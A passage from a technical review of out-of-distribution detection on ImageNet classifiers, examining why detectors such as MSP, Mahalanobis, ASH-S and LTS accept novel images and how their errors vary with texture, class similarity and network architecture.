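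But some of these pictures show zebras, which are a known class. *In or Out?* notes that the category "often" shows zebra stripes but gives no count, and Li and colleagues do not report removing the zebra pictures. Other striped things, such as tigers and T-shirts, also belong to known classes.

A rough calculation shows how many known objects it would take to explain the result. Let $q$ be the share of striped images that show a known object, $A_{\text{known}}$ the AUROC on those images, and $A_{\text{novel}}$ the AUROC on the rest. The AUROC for the whole category is then

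$$A = q\,A_{\text{known}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{novel}}.$$

Suppose the detector handles the truly novel striped images as well as it handles Textures in general. Hendrycks and colleagues report an AUROC of 80% on Textures for MSP on ResNet-50. In the extreme case, every zebra scores higher than every validation photograph, so $A_{\text{known}}$ is zero. Setting $A$ to 50% then gives $q = 0.375$.

Each category in Textures has 120 images. Known objects such as zebras could bring the AUROC for the striped category down to 50%, with the other striped images at 80%, only if they appeared in at least 45 of its images. That minimum assumes the zebra images outscore every validation photograph. If they outscored only 90% of the photographs, the number would be about 51. If they scored like ordinary known images, no number of zebra images would be enough.

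About a quarter of the images in Textures contain known objects, so the striped category would need a considerably higher share for known objects to explain the result. That is possible, since people often photograph zebras for their stripes. Looking through the category's 120 pictures could settle the matter. Until someone does, the result is weak evidence that stripes on novel objects fool detectors.

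Computer-generated stripes avoid the zebra problem. *In or Out?* includes one test set of images divided into 4 to 20 horizontal bands of random colours, and another with vertical bands made the same way. On DeiT3-B, a transformer trained only on ImageNet-1k, MSP accepted 57.5% of the horizontal-band images and 0.5% of the vertical ones. The sets differ only in the direction of the bands, so the presence of stripes can't explain the difference. Horizontal bands may look more like a landscape, or like a window shade, which is a known class.

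### Images with no texture at all

The striped images belong to the 17 synthetic tests that *In or Out?* provides alongside NINCO, each with 400 images. The test images range from plain black to random noise, and a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images at the standard threshold. The researchers intended these as easy cases that could arise in practice, for instance when something covers a camera lens.

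The table below shows the share of images accepted. "Single colour" images are filled with one randomly chosen colour. "Smooth noise" is random noise blurred into large soft patches and then stretched to the full range of brightness. "Pretrained" networks were first trained on ImageNet-21k. BiT-m is a convolutional network related to ResNet.

| Network | Score | Black | Grey | Single colour | Smooth noise | Horizontal stripes |
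|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, pretrained | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| ViT-B, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-1k only | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 60.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-1k only | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27.5% | 87.5% |
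| BiT-m, pretrained | MSP | 0% | 0% | 13.5% | 41.5% | 9.8% |
| BiT-m, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results of 0 and 100 for black images are weaker evidence than they seem. The 400 images differ only in size and file format, so the test amounts to repeating one image 400 times.

Even so, a lack of texture alone does not make detectors reject an image. With the Mahalanobis score, the pretrained ConvNeXt-B accepts every flat grey image and almost no flat coloured ones. Neither kind has texture, so the difference must come from colour. On the ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1k, the Mahalanobis score accepts all flat images and MSP rejects them all, although both scores are computed from the same features.

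The short feature vectors of plain images, discussed in the previous section, may explain the Mahalanobis results. *In or Out?* also tested a cosine score, which compares the direction of an image's feature vector with the direction of each class average and ignores the vector's length. On both ConvNeXt networks, the cosine score accepted none of the black, white, grey or single-colour images. A different formula can therefore reverse the decision on the same plain image, but the comparison does not show whether length alone is responsible, because the cosine score also leaves out the covariance matrix.

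MSP's rejection of flat images fits the texture explanation but is weak evidence for it. A black rectangle has no texture, but it also has no shape, object or scene, so a detector that relied entirely on shape should reject it too. Smooth images that a logit-based score accepts are more informative. On BiT-m, the energy score accepts 65.2% of the smooth-noise images and 62.5% of another set with soft variations around a single colour, so fine texture is not necessary for acceptance on that network.

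These results would contradict the texture explanation more directly if the same detector accepted smooth synthetic images and rejected plain photographs of known classes. Nobody appears to have tested both on one network. *In or Out?* did not test LTS, the detector whose rejected photographs appear in the galleries. Blurred noise is also a poor substitute for a photograph of a mug on a table, because it has no edges or recognisable parts.

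NINCO includes 68 photographs of sky, which tend to be smooth. On the pretrained ViT-B, MSP accepted 22.1% of them, compared with an average of 51.9% across NINCO's 64 classes. On the pretrained ConvNeXt-B, MSP accepted 20.6% and the maximum logit 25.0%, but the energy score accepted 64.7%, above its NINCO average of 43.3%. Many weakly supported classes must have together raised the energy score of these photographs, so the energy score may accept a plain picture that the maximum logit rejects.

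### What tends to come with low texture

None of the studies cited here isolates the effect of texture on detection scores for ImageNet-1k. In real photographs, a smooth surface often comes with a blank background, a small object, low contrast, an unusual view or little context. Each could lower a score for a different reason. An unusual view, for example, can hide the contours of familiar parts while leaving the texture intact.

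Background is the rival cause with the most direct evidence. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that photographs of birds and butterflies often have branches or flowers behind the animal, much like the nature scenes in the novel collections. A network that learns to use this scenery may respond strongly to a novel image that contains it.

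To test a remedy, they trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and applied its final layer to each position in the feature grid separately. They treated a position as background if it gave the correct class a probability below 1%. Then they trained the network a little further, with a penalty for each background position whose feature vector $a_j$ was longer than a limit $\mu$:

$$\max(\lVert a_j \rVert_2 - \mu,\, 0).$$

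The penalty used only photographs of known classes, yet it also made the feature vectors of novel images from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures much shorter. This suggests that the backgrounds of known-class images and the contents of novel images activate some of the same features.

The experiment does not separate background from texture, since grass, bark and foliage are both. A position can also fall below 1% because it covers an uninformative part of the object, such as a bird's plain flank. Ye and colleagues also changed the network, so their result does not show how many false acceptances on an ordinary ImageNet-1k classifier come from shared backgrounds.

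If scenery raises detection scores, the score of a known object in front of a blank wall would lack that increase. Networks can still recognise objects on plain backgrounds. In a study by Geirhos and colleagues, networks correctly classified almost all of 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds. But the researchers had chosen photographs that all four networks got right, so the result does not show how often networks recognise such objects or how high the detection scores are.

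Overall complexity is another candidate. On CIFAR-10, as described earlier, most detection scores vary with how well an image compresses. But smooth objects, empty backgrounds and low contrast all make an image easier to compress, so file size can't be used to separate their effects. The synthetic tests also show no simple trend. On BiT-m, MSP accepts 81.0% of images made by shuffling all the pixels of an ImageNet photograph, which look like fine noise, 93.0% of similar images after blurring, and none of the plain black images.

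Li and colleagues found that a detector built from an image-generating model also often accepts texture images. They used a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet-1k to remove noise from images, and treated a large error as a sign of novelty. The method worked reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, where the model often reconstructed the images accurately although it had never trained on them. Repeated patterns may be easy to reconstruct, in which case a detector can accept them without confusing them with any known class.

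The zoomed-in ostrich from the ImageNet-OOD study is a small piece of evidence that context can matter separately from texture. Zooming in makes the feathers fill more of the frame, but it cuts out the surroundings and part of the bird's outline. The energy score dropped, whereas it should have stayed high if it depended on texture.

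## Why is a novel image accepted as known?

Detectors accept a novel image when the network gives it features close to those of a known class. This happens most often when the novel object resembles a known one, although networks also confuse objects that no person would mix up.

### How acceptance rises with similarity

At the standard threshold on ResNet-50, ASH-S, a version of ASH, accepts 10.9% of the images in Textures and 70.8% of those in SSB-hard. Some images in both sets contain known objects, which distorts these figures but cannot explain the gap. Even if ASH-S accepted every SSB-hard image with a known object, it would have to accept half of the truly novel images to reach 70.8%. On Textures, it accepts at most 14.6% of the truly novel images, even if it rejects every image with a known object.

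*Sparsity as a Key* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compares 12 existing detectors and a new one on the transformer ViT-B/16. The table gives the average FPR@95 of six of these 13 detectors on near-OOD images (SSB-hard and NINCO) and far-OOD images (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O).

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.9% | 51.7% |
| ReAct | 84.5% | 53.9% |
| ViM | 73.8% | 29.2% |
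| Nearest neighbour | 70.5% | 31.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.1% | 30.0% |
| Oh and colleagues' score | 65.2% | 24.8% |

Twelve of the 13 detectors accept more of the near images than of the far ones. The exception is ASH, which accepts about 95% of both on this network.

The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) is a fairer test of similarity than the near/far grouping, which reflects difficulty rather than meaning. SSB's novel classes are chosen by their distance from the known ones in the WordNet tree, so those in SSB-hard are close in meaning and those in SSB-easy are distant. Contamination hid most of the effect of similarity in the full sets, where EVA02-L's lowest error rates are nearly the same. On the cleaned samples, they are 24.0% for SSB-hard and 7.3% for SSB-easy.

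Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues measured similarity in finer steps in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024), using iNat2021, a collection of photographs of 10,000 species. They trained some ResNet-50 networks from scratch on 745 bird species and others on 1,501 insect species. They then sorted the remaining species by the number of steps up the tree of life to the nearest ancestor shared with a training species. For the bird networks, one step means another bird of the same genus, four steps a bird from a different order, and seven steps a plant or fungus.

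When novel species were one step away from known ones, the maximum logit separated the two with an AUROC of only 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. Detection was much easier at greater distances with all three kinds of score the researchers used. At short distances, the network confidently classifies images of a novel category as a similar known one, an error Lang and colleagues call the "familiarity trap".

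The trend reversed at the last step, where plants and fungi were harder to detect than distantly related animals. Lang and colleagues suspect this is because plants often appeared in the background of the training photographs. If so, an image of an organism only distantly related to every known class can still contain a lot of familiar detail.

They also tried to weaken the trap by training networks to identify species while suppressing features that reveal the genus, family or order. The AUROC for birds of the same genus rose from 68.0% to 69.9%. But networks trained to identify genus, family and order as well as species reached 69.3%, so the small gain is weak evidence that features shared by related species cause the trap.

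The effect may be larger or smaller on ImageNet. Lang and colleagues avoided ImageNet partly because its hierarchy poorly reflects how specific a class is, which is also a reason to treat SSB's distances as approximate.

### The hardest classes in NINCO

NINCO's per-class results show which kinds of novel object a detector accepts. The best detector in *In or Out?*, the Mahalanobis score on a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, accepted an average of 27.5% of novel images per class, but far more in some of the hardest classes.

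| Novel class | Known class that networks confuse it with | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% |
| Donut | Bagel | 84% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% |

Many people would also misidentify the seal and the spider, but few would mistake a donut for a bagel. Replacing the ViT with a ConvNeXt-B while keeping the same score rarely helps with classes where the ViT accepts a large share of the images. The ConvNeXt-B also accepts many images of long-tailed silverfish, an insect that the ViT usually rejects.

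The fur seals can be distinguished from sea lions in the photographs. A ViT trained to recognise the classes of ImageNet-21k, which include "fur seal", labelled 92% of them correctly and called only 6% sea lions. The detector's network had also trained on ImageNet-21k before it was adapted to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, yet the detector accepted nearly every fur seal. Either the adaptation weakened the features that distinguish the two animals, or those features remained and the Mahalanobis score gave them too little weight.

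### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Training rewards a classifier for telling its own classes apart. ImageNet-1k has one class for sea lions and none for any other seal, so a network can classify all its training photographs correctly without learning what distinguishes a sea lion from a fur seal. If a novel image $x'$ and a known image $x$ produce the same penultimate features, then any score $g$ computed from those features must treat them alike:

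$$a(x') = a(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(a(x')) = g(a(x)).$$

Switching from MSP to the energy score or to nearest-neighbour distance would not help with such a pair, because all three use the same vector.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it learned to classify with 95% accuracy. When they then showed it dogs, the features it computed overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from known images with an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance. Whiskers, fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network could classify its training images without learning features that distinguish cats from dogs.

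In another of their experiments, a small network trained only on cars and trucks classified many dogs as trucks, and its confidence covered the same range as for real trucks. This would surprise a person, since dogs do not look like trucks. The network had presumably learned a few patterns that occur more often in trucks than in cars, and the pictures of dogs happened to contain them. A detector relies on similarity in the network's features, which only partly matches similarity as people see it.

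Separating ImageNet's 1,000 classes requires many more distinctions than separating two or three, so ImageNet networks should make fewer mistakes of this kind. They still accept many images that look nothing like a known class. Li and colleagues tested MSP on a ResNet-50, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known-class images. It accepted 77.4% of the images in ImageNet-OOD and 70.3% of those in iNaturalist, whose plant photographs rarely contain a known object. The network may accept these plants partly because foliage also appears in the backgrounds of known-class photographs.

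### How much could any detector recover from the features?

To find out how much evidence of novelty the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to distinguish the features of known images from those of novel images from one test set. Real detectors don't have novel images from the test set to train on. They tested the oracle on held-out images, using features from two ResNets and two vision transformers, with ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the novel sets.

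Even the oracle could not fully separate the groups on the harder sets. Li and colleagues attribute its remaining error, one minus its AUROC, to indistinguishable features.

They also asked how much of the Mahalanobis score's error came from irrelevant features, meaning directions in the feature vector that say nothing about novelty but still count toward the distance. They found the directions in which the known and novel features together varied most. They then computed the Mahalanobis score from only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 of these, choosing whichever number gave the best AUROC on that test set. If $A_{\text{oracle}}$, $A_{\text{selected}}$ and $A_{\text{Maha}}$ are the AUROCs of the oracle, the Mahalanobis score on the selected directions and the ordinary Mahalanobis score, the total error splits as follows:

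$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}.$$

Selecting directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. On the vision transformers, it removed nearly all the avoidable error, as measured against the oracle.

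A simplified calculation shows how irrelevant directions can make novel images hard to detect. Suppose a network has 768 features, as ViT-B does, and that after the Mahalanobis weighting the features of known images vary independently in every direction with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a known image from its class mean is then 768 on average, with a standard deviation of about 39. If novel images differ from known ones in only five directions, by three standard deviations in each, their average squared distance is larger by $5 \times 3^2 = 45$. That is little more than the standard deviation for known images, and the AUROC is about 78%. If the score used only 32 directions, including the right five, the average squared distance would be 32 for known images and 77 for novel ones, the standard deviation for known images would be 8, and the AUROC would exceed 99%.

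A real detector cannot make this selection because the useful directions depend on the novel images. With ViT-S/16, the 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection considerably worse on Textures and iNaturalist. ViM and Relative Mahalanobis, a variant of the Mahalanobis score, are designed to discount irrelevant directions using known images alone. With the vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD, they did little better than the plain Mahalanobis score and sometimes did worse.

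Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on larger networks, up to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer pretrained on internet images. Even on that network, the error from indistinguishable features on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%. A 5% error corresponds to an AUROC of 95%, which would mean an FPR@95 of about 25% if the oracle's scores for known and novel images were normally distributed with equal variance. On the same network, the usual scores accept more of ImageNet-OOD (56.2% for MSP and 44.8% for the maximum logit), so they leave a good deal of the available evidence unused.

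Li and colleagues go too far in calling the oracle's error irreducible. The oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the features, while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores draw curved ones, which might separate images that a flat one cannot. Detectors can also use earlier layers, as PRISM does, which may hold details that the penultimate features have lost. On the other hand, the oracle may look better than it should on Textures and iNaturalist, where it could separate images by the style of the collection instead of the novelty of the objects. This is less of a worry for ImageNet-OOD, whose images came from the same collection process as the known ones.

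### Which features do novel images activate?

The oracle shows how well the features separate two groups but not which features a novel image activates. Oh and colleagues studied these activations in ViT-B/16 with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a dense feature vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. They expanded the 768 features into 7,680, kept only the 128 largest values for each image, and trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the original vector from those 128 values.

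They then averaged the new features over the training images of each ImageNet class. The 5% with the highest averages are the core features of that class. Different classes shared almost no core features, except for some related classes such as breeds of cat.

Novel images mainly activated the core features of the class the network assigned them to. For example, iNaturalist photographs that the network labelled "plant pot" strongly activated the core features of plant pots and hardly activated those of rose hips, an unrelated class. Images from NINCO, Textures and OpenImage-O showed the same pattern.

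Some agreement of this kind is inevitable. The classifier labels an image "plant pot" because the image's features raise the logit for that class, so at least some of them are likely to be typical of the class. Oh and colleagues did not examine what the individual features depict. Photographs of plant pots usually contain plants, so the core features of "plant pot" may partly be features of leaves, which images from iNaturalist, a collection of plants, could also activate.

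The more informative finding is that novel images, on average, activated the core features of their assigned class more weakly than known images did, as the Familiarity Hypothesis would predict. Novel images also spread their activation more evenly, whereas known images concentrated it in the few strongest features of the class.

Oh and colleagues built their detection score on the second difference. They take the strongest 15% of a class's features and divide each activation by the total, for both the image and the class average. This gives two sets of proportions, $P$ for the image and $Q$ for the class. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

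$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

A high value means "novel". Suppose a class has three such features with average proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An image with proportions of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 gets a divergence of 0.005, and one with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 gets 0.121. The score doesn't depend on how strongly an image activates the features overall, so halving all the activations would leave it unchanged.

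The score works well when the novel images are clearly different from known ones, accepting 17.8% of iNaturalist images, but it accepts 48.1% of NINCO and 82.4% of SSB-hard (all FPR@95). Some SSB-hard images contain a known object, but even if the score accepted all of those, it would have to accept about 70% of the truly novel images to reach 82.4%. Many novel images from closely related classes must therefore have profiles within the normal range for known images.

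The reported averages cover all novel images that received a given label, including those that any detector would reject, so they do not directly show whether the accepted images fully match the class profile or pass despite a visible difference. A comparison limited to the accepted images would show which is the case.

### When resemblance makes detection easier

One recent result seems to contradict the link between similarity and acceptance. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks of medical and industrial images. Most methods were worse at detecting a foreign object when it looked unlike the region of interest, the part of the image that the network relies on.

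In one set of tests, researchers trained networks on photographs of skin without ink marks to judge whether lesions were malignant, then tested detectors on photographs with ink. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is closer to the lesions' mostly reddish-brown color, than for black ink. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the game.

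Red and black marks might differ in other ways, such as size or position, so the researchers also changed the colours. In photographs with a colour chart, they recoloured reddish charts black and gave other charts the average colour of a lesion. Most methods still did better on the lesion-coloured charts.

An experiment with chest X-rays shows more clearly that the effect depends on what the network has learned. The researchers trained some networks to recognise enlarged hearts in ordinary X-rays, where the heart is bright, and others on copies with the heart darkened. They added a small square to the test images. For the networks trained on bright hearts, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 6.31% lower on average with a dark square than with a bright one. For the networks trained on dark hearts, it was 4.28% lower with a bright square than with a dark one.

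Anthony and colleagues say this challenges the common assumption that detection gets harder as novel data become more like the training data. But the two findings concern different kinds of resemblance. A fur seal replaces the object that the network should recognise, and it activates much the same features as a sea lion. An ink mark is added to a photograph that still shows a lesion. If the network's features hardly respond to black ink, they respond to the photograph much as they would to an ordinary lesion, and the detector accepts it. Red ink may activate the lesion features in an unusual combination, which a detector can detect. On this reading, both errors arise because the network learned only the features that its task required.

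The researchers propose a more specific cause for distance-based scores. On the ink images, differences in colour tended to change the features along directions in which the training images already varied widely (rank correlation 0.47). The Mahalanobis score gives little weight to such directions, so a large change in colour can have little effect on it. When the researchers removed the five directions that responded most to the colour of the marks, the gap between similar and dissimilar colours narrowed for several methods. Irrelevant features cause a similar problem on ImageNet. In both cases, the score's weights come from known images alone and do not reflect which directions will matter.

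The effect may be smaller on ImageNet. The medical networks sort one kind of object, with a typical colour or brightness, into two classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include objects of every colour, so a novel object has no single appearance to match. The effect was also much smaller for methods that use the network's outputs or its penultimate layer, such as MSP, ReAct and ViM. On the real skin photographs, the AUROC of these methods fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points between similar and dissimilar colours, compared with 7.1 points for methods that use hidden layers more broadly.

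Most of the missed images would not count as false acceptances on ImageNet. A photograph of a lesion with ink on it still shows a lesion, so a detector meant to find only new classes should accept it. Flagging it makes more sense for a detector meant to catch wrong labels, because accuracy fell by about 20 points on images with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink. Only two of the benchmarks, metal nuts and pills with ink on them, involve a new category, because the researchers count the ink as a new type of defect. These contain 16 and 18 novel images.

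A fairly simple direct test on ImageNet would be to recolour the objects in NINCO photographs towards or away from the usual colours of the class the network assigns, and measure how the scores change.

### Evidence of novelty that the final layer discards

Features with near-zero weights for a class hardly affect its logit, so the final layer can discard evidence that an image is novel. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this idea the attenuation hypothesis. In the final layers of several networks, they found that every feature has a large weight for at least one class and near-zero weights for others.

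Let $h_k$ be the list of products that the final layer adds up, along with a constant, to get the logit for class $k$:

$$h_{kj} = W_{kj}\,a_j.$$

Suppose a class has weights of 1, 1 and 0 for three features, and its training images have average features of (3, 3, 0). A novel image has features of (3, 2.5, 4). Without the constant, the logit is 6 for the average known image and 5.5 for the novel one, so the maximum logit barely separates them. The products of weights and features are also nearly the same, at (3, 3, 0) and (3, 2.5, 0). The difference is clear only in the original features, where the third is 4 when it should be near 0.

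Their detector, COSTARR, uses both lists. It joins an image's features and its products for the predicted class $k$ into one vector $c$, and compares this with the average vector $\bar c_k$ of training images that the network correctly assigned to that class. The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so their length doesn't matter. The final score is

$$s_{\text{COSTARR}} = \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \cos(c, \bar c_k)\bigr),$$

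where $\lambda$ is the largest logit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the example, the cosine for the novel image is 0.996 if one uses the products alone, 0.70 with the features alone and 0.81 with both.

The researchers compared COSTARR with other scores on five networks. The table shows the AUROC on NINCO, where known objects should not distort the results.

| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | PostMax | COSTARR |
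|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.8% | 72.9% | 72.2% | 81.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 79.9% | 76.5% | 81.7% | 86.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 83.1% | 82.0% | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| ViT-H | 82.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| Hiera-H | 83.5% | 78.6% | 87.2% | 90.7% |

COSTARR has the highest AUROC on every network, beating the maximum logit by 5 to 12 points. The features must therefore contain evidence of novelty that the largest logit leaves out. But COSTARR still ranks a novel NINCO image above a known one in almost one pair in five on ResNet-50 and one in eleven on Hiera-H.

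It is less certain that small weights destroy the evidence. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested versions of COSTARR that compared only the features or only the products with the class averages, without the logit. They measured performance by the area under the open-set classification rate curve, which counts known images only if they are both accepted and labeled correctly. On Hiera-H with NINCO, the features alone scored 80.9%, the products alone 80.7% and the maximum logit 70.6%. The products already include the small weights, so if those weights were the main problem on this network, the products should have scored much lower than the features. Most of the loss here seems to occur when the final layer adds the products into a single number, which hides the pattern they form.

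On ResNet-50, the products alone scored 36.5%, against 68.1% for the features, as expected if small weights cause novel images to be accepted. But these versions also assign each image the label of the most similar class average, so some of the difference may come from wrong labels on known images rather than from accepted novel ones.

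## How do the errors change with the network's architecture and training?

The same detector can outperform others on one network and do worse than chance on another. Architecture is part of the reason, but a detector's performance can also differ widely between two ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Nearly all published comparisons measure false acceptances, because the standard threshold rejects 5% of photographs of known classes on every network. Changing the network can still change which photographs are in that 5%, but there is much less evidence about this.

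### Five detectors on eight networks

Djurisic and colleagues compared LTS with other detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 are convolutional networks, and the ViT and Swin networks are transformers. The two MLP-Mixers process image patches with fully connected layers instead of convolution or attention. The table gives the average FPR@95 over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

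| Network | MSP | ASH-S | SCALE | OptFS | LTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.8% | 22.8% | 20.1% | 31.5% | 19.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 49.1% | 29.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 61.7% | 99.6% | 78.3% | 62.0% | 57.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | 65.2% | 99.6% | 92.8% | 68.6% | 65.1% |
| Swin-S | 59.7% | 99.4% | 92.0% | 61.5% | 49.4% |
| Swin-B | 62.8% | 99.4% | 79.1% | 63.0% | 64.0% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 69.4% | 98.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 74.8% |
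| MLP-Mixer-L | 76.0% | 99.4% | 96.9% | 82.6% | 78.0% |

ASH-S accepts 22.8% of the novel images on ResNet-50 and 99.6% on ViT-B/16. Some Places and Textures images contain known objects, which inflates both rates, but this cannot explain the ViT-B/16 rate because almost all the iNaturalist plants are truly novel.

On ViT-B/16, ASH-S has an AUROC of 16.5%, so a novel image scores higher than a known one in about five out of six pairs. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 83.5%, slightly above the 83.1% of MSP. The score therefore still separates the two groups, but in the wrong direction, and an engineer could not discover this without novel images to test on.

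SCALE also does worse than MSP on all six non-convolutional networks, though by a smaller margin than ASH-S. MSP's rate varies little and is between 60% and 76% on every network.

LTS accepts the smallest share of novel images on average over the eight networks, 54.8% compared with 66.3% for MSP, but about 93% of that advantage comes from the two convolutional networks. On the other six, LTS accepts 64.8% on average and MSP 65.8%. LTS is clearly better on ViT-B/16 and Swin-S, about equal on ViT-L/16, and worse on Swin-B and both Mixers. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the small average difference on these six, because Djurisic and colleagues varied the share of top features that LTS uses on five of the eight networks, and 5% worked well on all five.

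They suggest that features in these networks are more complex and less structured because attention lets every part of the image influence every other part. This cannot be the whole explanation, because LTS does worst on the Mixers, which have no attention. A more specific difference is the sign of the features.

### Why negative features matter

In ResNet-50, the last step before averaging sets every negative activation to zero, so none of the 2,048 penultimate features can be negative. MobileNetV2's penultimate features can't be negative either. A vision transformer usually ends with layer normalisation, which subtracts the features' average and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. The resulting features include both positive and negative values.

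The LTS factor divides the sum of all features by the sum of the largest few and squares the result. ASH-S and SCALE use the same ratio as an exponent. In a toy network with four features, where the top quarter is the largest feature, negative values change both factors greatly.

| Features | Sum | Largest | LTS factor (ratio squared) | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 3 | 1.78 | 3.79 |
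| (3, 1, −2, −1) | 1 | 3 | 0.11 | 1.40 |
| (3, 1, −4, −2) | −2 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The positive features are the same in all three rows. In the first row, the ratio measures how widely the activation is spread, as its designers intended. In the other two, negative values prevent it from measuring this. In the second row, they cancel most of the sum, and the LTS factor falls to a sixteenth of its value in the first row. In the third, the sum is negative, so squaring turns a lower ratio into a higher factor.

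LTS avoids this because it first sets negative features to zero, so all three images get 1.78. Ignoring those features may be one reason LTS gains so little over MSP on these networks.

ASH-S has a further problem because it also deletes the smaller features before computing the logits. On ResNet-50 these are mostly weak activations, but on a transformer they include every strongly negative feature, and a negative feature with a negative weight for a class raises that class's logit.

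Suppose a class has weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1. A known image with features (2, 1, −2, −2) gets a logit of 7, and a novel image with features (3, 2, 1, 0) gets 4. If ASH-S keeps only the largest feature of each, the logits become 2 and 3. ASH-S then multiplies each logit by the exponential of the feature sum before pruning divided by the sum after. This factor is exp(−1/2) = 0.61 for the known image and exp(6/3) = 7.39 for the novel one, so the final logits are 1.2 and 22, and the novel image now scores higher. SCALE only multiplies the features and removes none, which would explain why it is less affected.

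The toy example shows how a reversal can happen, but nobody appears to have traced the real one on ViT-B/16 to this cause.

According to Djurisic and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues showed in 2024 that many activation-shaping methods fail outside the architectures their designers used, and proposed OptFS as a remedy. OptFS uses training images to work out how to reshape a network's features, whereas ASH-S applies one fixed rule to every network. OptFS does not collapse on any of the six networks with negative features, so reshaping such features is not always harmful.

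However, its advantage there is modest. The version in the table accepts more novel images than MSP on all six, with differences ranging from slight to substantial. Its AUROC is better on the four transformers, for instance 85.8% compared with 83.1% on ViT-B/16.

Comparing the eight networks does not separate the effect of feature sign from that of convolution, because the two convolutional networks are also the two without negative features. ConvNeXt helps separate these effects because it is convolutional but applies layer normalisation before its final layer, so its features can be negative. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran detectors on two ConvNeXt networks, a ResNet-50 and five transformers. The table gives the FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k, the set of novel images from the validation set.

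| Network | MSP | ASH-S | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 86.4% | 91.0% | 82.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.0% | 95.9% | 79.7% | 70.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 77.3% | 86.7% | 75.6% | 68.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 78.0% | 95.1% | 84.6% | 76.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3% | 95.7% | 69.2% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 79.1% | 96.3% | 69.9% | 70.1% |
| EVA02-L | 70.5% | 87.2% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 94.2% | 93.0% | 74.8% |

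ASH-S and MSP perform almost the same on ResNet-50, but ASH-S accepts 9 to 18 points more than MSP on every other network, including both ConvNeXts. This pattern fits the explanation based on sign better than one based on convolution.

Sign does not explain all of the results. ASH-S has an AUROC of 56.0% on this ViT-B/16, which is close to chance rather than reversed. SCALE did much worse than MSP on the other ViT-B/16 but does better here, accepting 70.8% of novel images compared with MSP's 78.3%. The novel images differ between the two studies, and the two networks may also have been trained differently.

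### How the length of the features distorts distance

The Mahalanobis columns show another way in which a score can suit some networks and not others. Müller and Hein traced the failure of the Mahalanobis score on SwinV2-B to feature vectors that vary too much in length. The effect is easiest to see after a change of coordinates that makes the shared covariance matrix the identity, so that the score becomes ordinary squared distance. If an image's vector has length $r$, the class mean has length $m$, and the angle between them is $\theta$, then

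$$\lVert a-\mu \rVert^2 = r^2 + m^2 - 2rm\cos\theta.$$

The distance depends on length as well as direction. Suppose the class mean has length 10.

| Image | Length | Cosine of the angle | Squared distance | Squared distance with all lengths set to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known photograph | 15 | 0.9 | 55 | 0.2 |
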